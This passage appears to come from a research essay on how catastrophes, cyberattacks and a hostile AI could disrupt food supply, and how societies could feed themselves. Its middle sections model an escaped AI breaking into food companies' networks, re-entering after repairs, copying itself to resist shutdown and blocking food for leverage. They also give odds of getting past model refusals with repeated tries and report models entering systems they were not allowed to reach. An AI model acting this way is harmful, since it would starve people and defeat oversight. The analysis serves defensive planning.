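*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the later yield losses to estimate what would happen to trade in the same four crops. It starts with trade in 2022 and cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. In this estimate, most countries lose 25–50% of their imports.

For comparison, the study also modelled a nuclear war whose smoke blocked sunlight and reduced wheat yields by a similar amount. In that scenario, most countries lost 50–100% of their imports because the war hit the main exporters hardest. An infrastructure loss spreads the damage more evenly, so most countries keep trading wheat within much the same groups. Britain, Ireland and Iran are among the few that might move to a completely different group.

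The import losses could be much larger if governments restricted exports to feed their own people. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, keeps 60 and exports 40. If yields fall by 40%, it harvests 60 tonnes, and in the model it exports 24 of them and keeps 36. But its government could ban exports and keep all 60 tonnes, as much as the country kept before, leaving none for foreign buyers.

Jehn and colleagues deliberately left out such economic reactions and the wider effects of losing industry. Ships need fuel, and Petermann and colleagues expected German ports to largely stop working because they couldn't load or unload ships. Losing imports matters even where local harvests hold up fairly well, because many African cities rely on imported wheat.

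These studies support one another less than independent studies would. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, co-authored all the models of food, crops and trade described here. The trade model also takes its yields from Moersdorf and colleagues, so if those yields are wrong, the trade estimates are wrong too.

### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

People who warn about electromagnetic pulses often say that a long collapse of the grid could kill up to 90% of Americans. Weiss and Weiss, in *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), cite Peter Vincent Pry's 2015 testimony to Congress for this figure. They found no published model behind it and couldn't confirm its original source. The chairman of a congressional commission on such pulses had testified in 2004 without estimating deaths. The commission itself wrote, much more vaguely, that "many people will die"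 if much of the grid stays down for long.

The argument for very high deaths starts with the fact that fewer than 2% of Americans now live on farms, down from nearly 40% in 1900. Lowell Wood, another witness before Congress, said that without fuel for farm machinery, Americans would miss the harvest and starve the following winter. The argument explains how a year without power could cause a famine, but it doesn't show that nine in ten people would die.

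We can roughly test the 90% figure against the pessimistic case of Blouin and colleagues. If half of normal food supplies remained, half of Americans could eat a full diet even if the others got nothing. Hunger alone would kill at most about half the population, unless much of the food spoiled or could not be reached. Killing 90% would require supplies to fall to about a tenth of normal for months, or disease and a lack of water to kill most people first. For comparison, about a third of Leningrad's population died over the whole siege.

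The test isn't decisive, because the 90% claim usually assumes that nearly all of the grid is gone. Jehn thinks a complete blackout would probably resemble the pessimistic case but might cause a total collapse of society. Nobody can rule out 90%, but it is a guess about the worst case that others can't check. A claim of tens of millions of deaths would be easier to defend, since that many people could die in the pessimistic case if Americans shared the food badly.

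Even if the claim were right, about 306 million people would die, or less than 4% of humanity. This would be by far the deadliest famine in history, but not a global catastrophe unless hundreds of millions also died elsewhere.

### Whether a cyberattack could cause a year of damage

An AI could probably attack a grid more easily through its computers than by setting off a nuclear explosion above it. Whether this could cause a famine depends largely on how long repairs would take.

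Software can destroy machines. In 2010 investigators discovered a computer worm that had wrecked 10–20% of Iran's uranium centrifuges, though it probably disrupted the nuclear programme only briefly. A cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 did little damage, partly because the grid was not fully automated. This protection is shrinking in the United States, where utilities were spending more than $1.4 billion a year on replacing manually operated equipment with computer-controlled systems, according to Weiss and Weiss.

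To keep the power off for a year through damage alone, an attack would have to ruin slow-to-replace equipment in many places before operators could protect it. Some large equipment is built to order, and Weiss and Weiss reported waits in normal times of one to two years from American factories and nearly three years from abroad. The waits would be longer if many countries needed replacements at once and the factories had no power.

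But a widespread blackout can be short. In March 1989 a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in 93 seconds and left six million people without power for nine hours. The rapid collapse probably protected equipment from overheating, so operators could restart the grid the same day.

Engineers disagree sharply even about physical threats they have studied for decades. Of three studies of how a nuclear pulse would affect American power lines and large equipment, one predicted little damage, another predicted the collapse of the entire grid, and a third, funded by the electricity industry, predicted damage to only a few scattered pieces of equipment. Estimates for a severe solar storm vary just as much. Noy and Uher cite one study in which about 130 million Americans lose power for months or years, and others in which the interruption is short.

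No cyberattack has come close to causing the week-long blackout that GovAI studied, let alone damage that disabled a national grid for a year. More capable AI could change that, but the claim that damage alone could disable a grid for a year is much stronger than the claim that it could do so for weeks, and there is little evidence for it.

However, repeated attacks, or a deliberate shutdown to contain an AI, could keep the power off for a year even if the equipment still worked. The length of the blackout would then depend on who controlled the computers.

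## Whether an AI could gain and keep control of food logistics

An AI could gain control of food deliveries if companies gave it the work or if it broke into their computers. Companies already leave much of the work to software, though people can still overrule nearly all of its decisions. Breaking in became much easier during 2026. An AI trying to cause a famine would find gaining control far easier than stopping deliveries for months while thousands of people, using AI systems of their own, tried to restart them.

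### What software decides, and who can overrule it

Large grocers and distributors use software for forecasting, ordering and routing, and some also use it to run warehouse robots or deal with suppliers. Most of these programs can do only one job, such as forecasting or planning routes. They can make costly mistakes, but they could not plan to take over a company. AI agents are more flexible. They are language models that can use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Food companies have only recently begun to use them, for jobs such as comparing suppliers.

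| Job | What the software decides | Who can overrule it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How much of each product a shop will probably sell | Planners and shop managers | The same day |
| Ordering | How much to send to each shop | Shop managers and head office | Until the daily deadline for orders |
| Routing | Which lorry carries which load, and in what order it makes its stops | Dispatchers and drivers | Minutes for one lorry, about a day for a fleet |
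| Warehouse robots | Where to store goods and which machine fetches them | Warehouse staff and engineers | Seconds to stop the robots, weeks or more to replace them |
| Purchasing agents | Which suppliers to approach and what price to offer | Buyers, who set limits and sign contracts | At once before signing, much more slowly afterwards |

The times are rough estimates for a company whose other systems still work. Companies seldom publish how often staff change the software's proposals, so the software may have more authority in practice than it has officially.

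A manager can overrule one order in seconds, but a chain with 500 shops and 20,000 products makes 10 million ordering decisions a day. Checking them all at five seconds each would take about 1,700 people a full working day. If the chain cut its range to 200 staple foods, about 17 people could do it. Managers who stopped trusting the software could therefore take back control of a basic food supply within a few days, but not of the usual range of products.

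Robots are harder to overrule. Staff can stop them at once, but must then move the food another way, and the long outage at M&S's automated warehouse suggests how slow that can be. With enough time, companies can reverse the decision to automate. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced that it would close three of the robot-run warehouses that fill its online orders.

Purchasing agents probably have the least authority over food so far. Walmart began letting a chatbot negotiate with some Canadian suppliers in 2021, but the trial covered goods such as shop equipment. Shoppers are starting to use agents too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that several people's agents can now add to one shared cart at the delivery company DoorDash.

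### When many companies make the same mistake

Forecasting programs are wrong every day, but many of their errors cancel out, because one chain orders too little bread while another orders too much. Fewer errors cancel if the chains use similar models trained on similar data. For n chains of equal size, each with a typical forecasting error of s, the typical error in their combined forecast is

s × √(1 ÷ n + (1 − 1 ÷ n) × r),

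where r is the correlation between any two chains' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For ten chains with typical errors of 10%, the combined error is about 3% if r is 0, and about 9% if r is 0.8.

If every chain ordered 9% too little, there would be gaps on the shelves but no famine. The error could grow, though, because tills can't record sales of bread that has already run out, and a crude program might treat low sales as low demand and order even less. Grocers know about this problem and their staff can see empty shelves, so to cause a famine, the error would have to go uncorrected for many days after people noticed it.

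Similar agents can also crowd into the same place. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had to choose between two services, A and B, for their jobs. They had an outdated report that A had no capacity. In one version, the researchers then showed the nine remaining agents that A had just completed a job. All nine had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices.

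The figures imply that A could complete six more jobs and B two. If all nine agents chose A, they would complete six jobs and leave B idle. If each instead chose A with a probability of 0.81 and B otherwise, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. Similarly, purchasing agents that learned one wholesaler had rice might all order from it and leave another's unsold. Human buyers do this too, and the first wholesaler can tell them to try elsewhere. The mistake would last longer if the wholesalers' agents were equally slow to share what they knew.

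A mistake can also spread through governments. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) imagine an AI forecasting that in five years, maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. The loss would be only 2% of the world's maize, but prices could rise sharply, growers might hoard their stocks, and governments might ban exports, as several large maize exporters did in 2008.

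An export ban can take more food off the world market than the predicted shortage would. Suppose countries trade 15% of the world's maize, and exporters with a third of that trade ban sales. Foreign buyers would lose the equivalent of 5% of the world's crop, which is two and a half times the predicted shortfall. The ban would do this harm years before the predicted fall in yields, even if the forecast were wrong.

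The AI in this hypothetical example controls nothing. Governments and growers choose how to react, and a government can lift an export ban as quickly as it imposed it. Five years' warning would also give farmers elsewhere time to plant more. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest sharing such forecasts only with appropriate organisations and under certain conditions. That might prevent some panic, but it would also give those organisations an advantage over everyone else. A leaked secret forecast could also cause more alarm than a public one. This kind of error would not stop lorries from delivering food, but it would raise prices and hurt poor people most.

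### Teams of agents that nobody has put in charge of safety

A grocer could give forecasting to one AI agent, ordering to another and routing to a third. Each might do its job well while none of them checked whether a particular town was getting food. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure in *Aligning AI Teams*, though their tests did not involve food.

In the main test, AI agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would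 bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. They tried five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most set-ups about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases, on average, than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the last two.

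More capable models didn't always have larger gaps between teams and single agents. In a second test, agents built a program to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Teams scored 12 to 17 points lower than single agents on safety with four of the models, but only 3 points lower with Mythos Preview. A company therefore can't tell how safely a team will work by testing a single agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

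Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap in the news test.

Letting the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. These measures also worked when teams wrote consulting proposals. All the models came from one company, so teams built on other models might behave differently.

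Agents that work for different people have another problem. Paliskara and colleagues ran 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. Either one agent acted for all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could usually message the others.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could communicate and 7% if they couldn't. Larger groups did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Some models from other companies often cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without asking.

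Another set of scenarios included shared food orders. One person might ask for only a side dish, and the test was whether the final order respected that. A single agent succeeded about twice as often as a group. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read it when it ordered. When the ordering system made agents read their messages before paying, 73% of the groups that had failed with Opus 5 succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% without that requirement.

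In a food shortage, agents for rival supermarkets might compete for the same lorries in much the same way, and nobody might give priority to baby formula or flour. This could waste a lot of transport when people most needed it. But groups with poor results in these tests got less done than they could have rather than stopping altogether, and people could step in within hours or days. The larger difficulty is that the best remedies need somebody in charge. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but nobody directs Britain's whole food supply chain.

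A government could instead let one AI coordinate deliveries for every company. In these tests, a single coordinator usually wasted less than separate agents did, though it still fell well short of the best possible result. But a single coordinator would be a single point of failure for the whole country, and an AI would need to take over only that system to control food deliveries.

### Breaking into one company's network

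The clearest evidence on intrusion comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In April 2026, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier test, on a small, weakly defended network.

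*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to last much longer.

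Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect public use.

Those safeguards would stop many people, but not everyone. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so a person might not get eight tries. Refusals offer much less protection against an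 AI that is already pursuing its own aims.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems they weren't supposed to reach, mostly by basic methods. None of these incidents involved food companies, but they suggest that an AI could enter a network by accident while doing something else, and that defenders can't assume a person is behind every intrusion.

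### Why getting in is easier than staying in

To cause mass death, an intruder would have to get into most of the country's food companies, reach the systems that move food at each one, and keep deliveries very low for several months.

Staying hidden helps an intruder remain in a network, but AI models seem to have improved less at this than at other skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security company Irregular, gave the model 52% for avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because no defenders were watching Zero Energy, and networks can be hardened to different degrees. Many food companies probably have weaker security than the targets in either test.

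A simple model shows why it matters whether an intruder can get back in. Suppose it has a chance e each day of entering any network it doesn't hold, and defenders have a chance x each day of removing it from any network it does. The share of networks it holds will settle at

e ÷ (e + x).

If an intruder starts with every network and has a 5% chance each day of losing each one, it will have about 1% of them after 90 days if it can never return. If it has a 20% chance each day of regaining each network it has lost, its share will settle at 80%. If repairs also remove the weakness the intruder used, so that this daily chance falls to 1%, its share will settle at about 17%.

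Companies can still deliver some food by hand after an intruder takes control of their networks. If the intruder controlled the networks of 80% of food companies and each of those companies still delivered half its usual amount, total deliveries would be 60% of normal. A city with Shanghai's farms and diet would then have about 1,900 kcal per person a day, enough to keep most healthy adults alive if people shared it well. If those companies could deliver only a tenth of their usual amount, total deliveries would fall to 28% of normal and the city would have about 1,200 kcal per person a day. Many people would die if that continued for a year.

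An intruder could also do harm without keeping control of any network. If it kept attacking, companies might leave their computers switched off for safety, as M&S did with many of its systems for a time. The intruder would not control where food went, but companies would lose the software they use to move it. This is probably the easiest way for an AI to cause a long disruption, but it would work only if companies could not manage by hand. A company could also defeat it by setting up a small, separate system for staple foods and keeping it off the internet.

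The AI would also need working computers to run on throughout those months. If it ran on an AI company's servers, the company could shut it down once it knew what was happening. If it had copied itself to many other places, people would have to find the copies. Each copy would still depend on electricity and machines that people maintain.

### Cheap attacks, and defenders who have AI too

The main counterargument is that an AI needn't succeed on the first try. Human attackers get tired, and skilled ones are scarce, but an AI can run many copies at once and attack again after every repair. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost in the AISI test, attacking 1,000 similar networks every week for six months would cost about $4.4 million in model usage. Real attacks against active defenders would probably cost more, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a government or an AI that could earn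 or steal it.

The number of AI-assisted cyberattacks is already growing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a large rise in September 2026, but that the NCSC had observed a marked one by 24 November. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

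Many of the attackers use models whose weights anyone can download, and no AI company can switch those models off. In 2025 AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber skills, and it has since measured a smaller gap. If a similar lag continued, people could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's skills by about autumn 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

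Defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its own cloud system. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, argues that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the makers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

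For now, the same tools may help attackers more than defenders. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. A food company that let an AI change its ordering system could stop its own deliveries by mistake, while an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. A company also has to install each fix, often on old equipment that it can't easily turn off. But the NCSC found that the recent attacks exploited no new weaknesses, so companies could prevent many such attacks with ordinary precautions, which would also reduce an intruder's chance of getting back in.

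Most human attackers have no reason to block food deliveries for months. Criminals usually want a ransom, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not change their goals. A country at war might block food to starve its enemy, and an AI that had escaped control might do it to gain leverage. Either would have to keep defeating the defenders, who could feed people by keeping even a modest share of deliveries running.

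Today's models could plausibly break into many food companies at once for a short time. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can hold even one well-defended company for months against people who know it is there, let alone most of a country's food companies. That could change quickly, because one OpenAI model did not solve AISI's hardest test and the next solved it in every completed run. It could also change if defenders relied on a single AI to protect every company, because a flaw in that AI, or its decision to stop cooperating, would expose them all at once.

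## Whether people could restore supply or feed themselves another way

Even if an AI kept food companies' systems down for months, millions would starve only if people failed to find other ways to move, share and grow food. People have several ways to do this, and most need little technology, but starting soon enough and finding the fuel would be hard. In the early 1990s Cubans lost about a third of their calories without mass starvation, but they are finding it very hard to cope with a severe fuel shortage in 2026.

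### The first weeks

Staff would start by moving food by hand, as they did at UNFI and Co-op. A bare ration needs little transport. One person can get 2,100 kcal a day from about 630 grams of wheat, so a city of ten million needs 6,300 tonnes a day, or about 250 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. If the grain is 150 km away and a lorry travels 3 km on a litre of diesel, the round trips use about 25,000 litres a day. An army or a few large haulage firms could plan these trips on paper. People also need fats, vitamins and baby formula, and somebody has to mill the wheat, but the total is still far less than a city's supermarkets normally receive.

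Rationing should come next, because otherwise people with money or a head start will take more than their share. If supplies fall to a fraction d of normal and a fraction q of the population goes on eating normally, everyone else gets

(d − q) ÷ (1 − q)

of a normal diet. For example, if supplies fall to 65% and half the people eat as usual, the other half get only 30%.

To ration food, a government needs a list of residents, a fixed amount per person, and control of enough food to provide that amount. If the list exists only on a computer that no longer works, officials have to make a new one while people are already queuing for food.

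Public food reserves give people time to restore supply or find other food. A 30-day reserve lasts 100 days if 40% of deliveries still arrive and people eat 70% of their usual diet.

### Grain grown for animals

Farmers in rich countries grow a great deal of grain for animals, and people can eat most of it. One person can live for a year on about 230 kg, so F tonnes of feed grain can support

F × e ÷ 0.23

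people for a year, where e is the share that is fit to eat and actually reaches them.

British farmers feed their animals very roughly 10 million tonnes of wheat and barley a year. That grain would support about 43 million people, more than 60% of the population, if all of it reached them, or about 22 million if half did. American farmers use roughly 150 million tonnes of maize a year as feed, enough for about 650 million people, nearly twice the US population.

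But these are yearly totals, and by early summer most of the grain is gone. Farmers would also have to stop feeding it to animals quickly, because each week of normal feeding in Britain uses about 190,000 tonnes, enough grain for ten million people for a month. A government would therefore have to ask farmers to slaughter pigs and chickens while shops still had food, which would be very unpopular if deliveries then resumed. People who lived mainly on maize for months would also need other foods, or maize treated with lime, to avoid pellagra, a dangerous vitamin deficiency.

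### Moving people and changing the crops

If food still couldn't reach a city, some residents would have to move to where there is food. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that governments plan in advance where people would go, looking first for shelter and water because people need those sooner than food. They think governments would have to negotiate and commit to these moves beforehand. Otherwise, an area with spare food might close its roads.

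Changing what farmers grow takes longest, since even fast crops need a few months. Denkenberger and colleagues favour crops that produce many calories per hectare, such as potatoes, sweet potatoes and lentils. A hectare that yields 20 tonnes of potatoes can feed about 20 people for a year, compared with 14 for an average hectare of American wheat. But one person's daily calories weigh about 2.7 kg as potatoes and 0.63 kg as wheat, so potatoes need more than four times as much transport and make most sense when grown close to the people who will eat them.

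### Feeding the world without industry

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) asked an extreme version of the question in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*. They supposed that electricity and industry failed everywhere and stayed off indefinitely, and concluded that farmers could still grow enough for everyone. They assumed that:

- yields would fall by 60%, to roughly their level before industry;
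- people would stop feeding edible crops to animals or turning them into fuel;
- people would halve the share of food lost after harvest, now about 35%;
- cattle would pull the ploughs, while legumes, manure and wood ash replaced factory-made fertiliser;
- 440 million people would move to continents with land to spare.

The 60% comes from historical yields. American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below the world average in 2000, and Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40% below it. Moersdorf and colleagues' crop model later gave smaller losses, so this assumption may be too pessimistic.

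On these assumptions, the world would produce about 2,400 kcal per person per day, or 115% of what people need. The average conceals large differences between continents:

| Continent | Food per person per day, before anyone moves | Stored food | People who would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 5,500 kcal | 9.7 months | 400 million arrive |
| South America | 3,300 kcal | 5.0 months | None |
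| Europe | 1,300 kcal | 6.9 months | 280 million leave |
| Asia | 2,200 kcal | 3.4 months | None |
| Africa | 1,800 kcal | 1.7 months | 160 million leave |
| Oceania | 7,400 kcal | 13.2 months | 40 million arrive |

Food stores could cover a shortfall in harvests for a while. If Europe's harvests provided 1,300 of the 2,100 kcal each person needed a day, its stores would last about 18 months. Africa's would last about a year. But people would have only stored food until the first harvest, and Africa has less than two months' worth.

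The 15% margin has also shrunk to roughly 4%, because the world's population has grown by about a tenth since 2016 and land farmed with oxen would yield no more now than it would have then. Asia would probably fall slightly short.

Cole and colleagues also identified backup sources of food, such as fish caught from sailing ships, calories extracted from crop residues, and new fields. They thought that with these, nobody would have to move to another continent. Clearing every forest would bring the total food supply to 380% of what people need, but Cole and colleagues would do this only as a last resort. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that many such ideas are still theoretical and need testing.

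The biggest gap in the study by Cole and colleagues, which they acknowledge, is that it covers only what was technically possible and leaves out economics and politics. Huge numbers of Europeans would have to emigrate, North Americans would have to let them in, and people who had never farmed would have to learn with tools that nobody had made yet. It is reasonable to believe that the land could feed most of humanity without industry, but much less reasonable to assume that people would manage these changes.

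This is still strong evidence against extinction. Denkenberger and colleagues think it unlikely that a loss of industry would directly kill everyone. They worry more that people might lose their cities and stop cooperating beyond small groups. If civilisation didn't recover for a very long time, an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could kill the survivors.

### Moving food without fuel

Denkenberger and colleagues also accept that losing industry would severely limit transport. They propose using animals to pull carts and converted cars, and fitting ships with sails.

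Animal-drawn carts would be a poor substitute for lorries. Denkenberger and colleagues treat 40 km as a day's journey without a motor. If a cart carries one tonne and the grain is 150 km away, a round trip takes about seven and a half days. To bring in 6,300 tonnes a day, a city of ten million would need about 47,000 carts on the road at once, along with drivers and trained animals that it almost certainly doesn't have.

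A country could therefore save a lot of lives in the first months by reserving diesel for food. Most rich countries that import oil have agreed to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, far more than supplying a bare food ration would use. They would still need electricity to pump the fuel out of the tanks. ALLFED's *2025 Highlights* describes a study of one possible source, ordinary cars modified to burn gas made from wood and generate electricity for critical services. A few of these cars could power fuel pumps, though not a whole city.

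### Cuba in the 1990s

Cuba is the best modern example of a whole country losing much of its food in peacetime. It had been importing about half its food when the collapse of the Soviet bloc, together with the American embargo, reduced its foreign trade by 80%, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*. Surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos found that average intake fell 36%, from 2,899 kcal a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*.

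Anaemia became more common, vitamin deficiency damaged many people's eyesight, and more people died of infections. Yet infant deaths fell from about 11 to 6 per 1,000 births between 1990 and 2000, according to Dunning (2001). *Energy Balance and Risk of Mortality in Spanish Older Adults* (Lassale, Hernáez and colleagues, 2021) cites research that linked lower food intake and a doubling in the number of physically active people to half as many deaths from diabetes and 20–35% fewer from heart and circulatory disease. A poorer, thinner population would not have had those benefits, which went to people who had fat to lose.

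Sharing was probably one reason Cuba avoided mass starvation. If half of Cubans had kept eating 2,899 kcal a day in 1993, the other half would have had only 827. The government already had a rationing system before the crisis, having given every household a ration book under a 1962 law, according to *Overview of Cuba's Food Rationing System*. It had also drawn up rationing schedules for a war, according to Cuba Platform's *The Special Period*.

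But Cubans also had more food to share than people in the worst famines. Their average intake at its lowest was higher than that of the men in the Minnesota experiment, and it fell over about five years, which gave farmers and officials time to adjust. There was no war, clinics stayed open, and nobody needed heating to survive the winter. It's hard to separate these causes, but the amount of food probably mattered most, since rationing can't keep a population healthy on 1,000 kcal a day per person. Cuba is good evidence that a country can live for years on two-thirds of its usual food, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a city that lost nearly all its food in a week.

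### Cuba in 2026

Cuba is in its worst energy crisis since the 1959 revolution, which an American oil blockade has made worse. Diario Libre's *Del tractor al buey* (2026) reports that a litre of diesel costs more than $3, about half the average monthly state salary, and that some homes have gone 70 hours without electricity. In July, the third national blackout of the year left 9.6 million people without power, according to South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026).

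Cubans are responding in some of the ways that Cole and colleagues recommend. Farmers are ploughing with oxen, and near Havana they have replaced profitable crops with cassava, a starchy root, to try to feed people (Expreso, *Del tractor al buey*, 2026). Traders carry food on horse carts and modified bicycles (Hernandez, *Cuba's Food System Faces Collapse*, 2026).

These methods move some food, but few people can afford it. An ear of maize that sells for 30 pesos on the farm costs 200 to 250 in Havana, a difference that *Widespread Hunger in Cuba* (Gomez, 2026) attributes to transport. In November, a carton of eggs cost 3,200 pesos, roughly a month's pension, according to ABC News' *Charity-run kitchens in Havana feed a growing number of Cubans* (2026).

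Rationing can share out food fairly, but someone still has to obtain the food and bring it to the shops. Cuba still has its ration system and state canteens, but the government can't keep them supplied. The ration system used to take about $2 billion of food imports a year, ABC News reports, or roughly $200 a person. The government also has more than 4,400 canteens, part of a network it created in the 1990s. *El hambre en Cuba alcanza niveles preocupantes* (Pradas, 2026) reports that, according to people who use them, on many days they get only white rice and broth.

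### When relief fails

Most of the famines in this history happened when people with power blocked relief or were too slow to allow it. War blocks relief most directly, as in Sudan.

Governments can also block aid or argue over it. In June 2026 the World Food Programme approved a $116 million plan to help Cuba until 2030. The Cuban government accused Washington of trying to stop it, according to Diario de Cuba's *Para una Cuba con hambre, el PMA aprueba un plan* (2026). Even without obstruction, the plan's average yearly budget is less than 2% of what Cuba used to spend each year on food imports for rations.

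Aid can also be held up after it arrives. That same month, Cuban officials said a lack of fuel was slowing the unloading of rice donated by China. Diario de Cuba's *Con los cubanos hambrientos, el régimen tiene combustible para reprimir* (2026) objected that the government had fuel for repression. Whoever is right, the people who allocate scarce diesel may not give it to food lorries.

Some governments make a famine worse by hiding it. In China in the late 1950s, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state based its grain quotas on those reports. Suppose a district harvests 100 tonnes but reports 150, and the state takes 30% of the reported amount. The district keeps 55 tonnes instead of the 70 it would have kept with an accurate report. A government that relied on faulty software for its figures could make the same mistake without anyone lying. That is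 a good reason to check some warehouses in person.

Hoarding can empty the shops long before a country runs out of food. If all British households bought an extra week's food in the same few days, they would take about seven of the ten days' worth of food in the warehouses.

An opponent that kept undoing repairs would be harder to deal with than any of these, because relief normally gets better with practice. But people can store food, so even brief repairs help. Suppose deliveries run normally for three days in every ten, and companies make half the normal deliveries by hand on the other seven. On average, 65% of normal supplies would get through, which is enough to keep most people alive if they share the food equally. To cause mass death, the opponent would also have to stop the manual deliveries or make drivers too frightened to work.

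### The food cost of shutting down an AI

Governments might cut food supplies themselves if they had to shut down networks or electricity to stop an AI, as Denkenberger and colleagues and Gruetzemacher note. The harm to the food supply would depend largely on how long the shutdown lasted. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI is working against people, and for accidents recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people could reset quickly, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Most cities' food stocks would outlast a halt of a few days. Against a hostile AI, governments would keep the shutdown in place until they were sure the danger was over, which could take longer than the food would last.

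A simplified calculation shows the dilemma. Suppose an AI has a probability p of killing D people if nobody acts, a shutdown would remove a fraction s of that risk, and the shutdown itself would kill C people. It saves lives on average only if

p × s × D > C.

If the AI might kill 100 million people, and a shutdown would halve that risk but leave a million people dead for lack of food, water and medicine, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of the AI killing those 100 million without it is above 2%. If good preparation reduced the deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2%.

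Food reserves therefore help even if no AI ever attacks the food supply. They let leaders act earlier and on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher argues that this would give an AI considering a takeover more reason to expect a shutdown, which might deter it.

But governments that expect shutdowns to do less harm may also order them too readily, and it would be terrible if 100,000 people died because of a false alarm. Denkenberger and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a backup plan might make people less careful about protecting the grid. It might also discourage attackers, who would have less to gain. With no evidence on which effect is larger, they assumed that the two cancel out. I would also have any shutdown plan specify which mills, waterworks and fuel depots would keep their power.

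### What countries have prepared

National food reserves vary greatly in size. The table shows how long some would last if nothing more arrived and people ate 70% of their usual amount of the stored foods.

| Place | Food in reserve | How long it would last | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About ten days' food in company warehouses | Two weeks | No public stockpile, and untested rationing powers |
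| Large Chinese cities | At least 15 days of grain and cooking oil | Three weeks | Little fresh food |
| Switzerland | Two to four months of staple foods | Three to six months | Needs working transport |
| Finland | About nine months of grain | About a year | Grain only, which needs milling |

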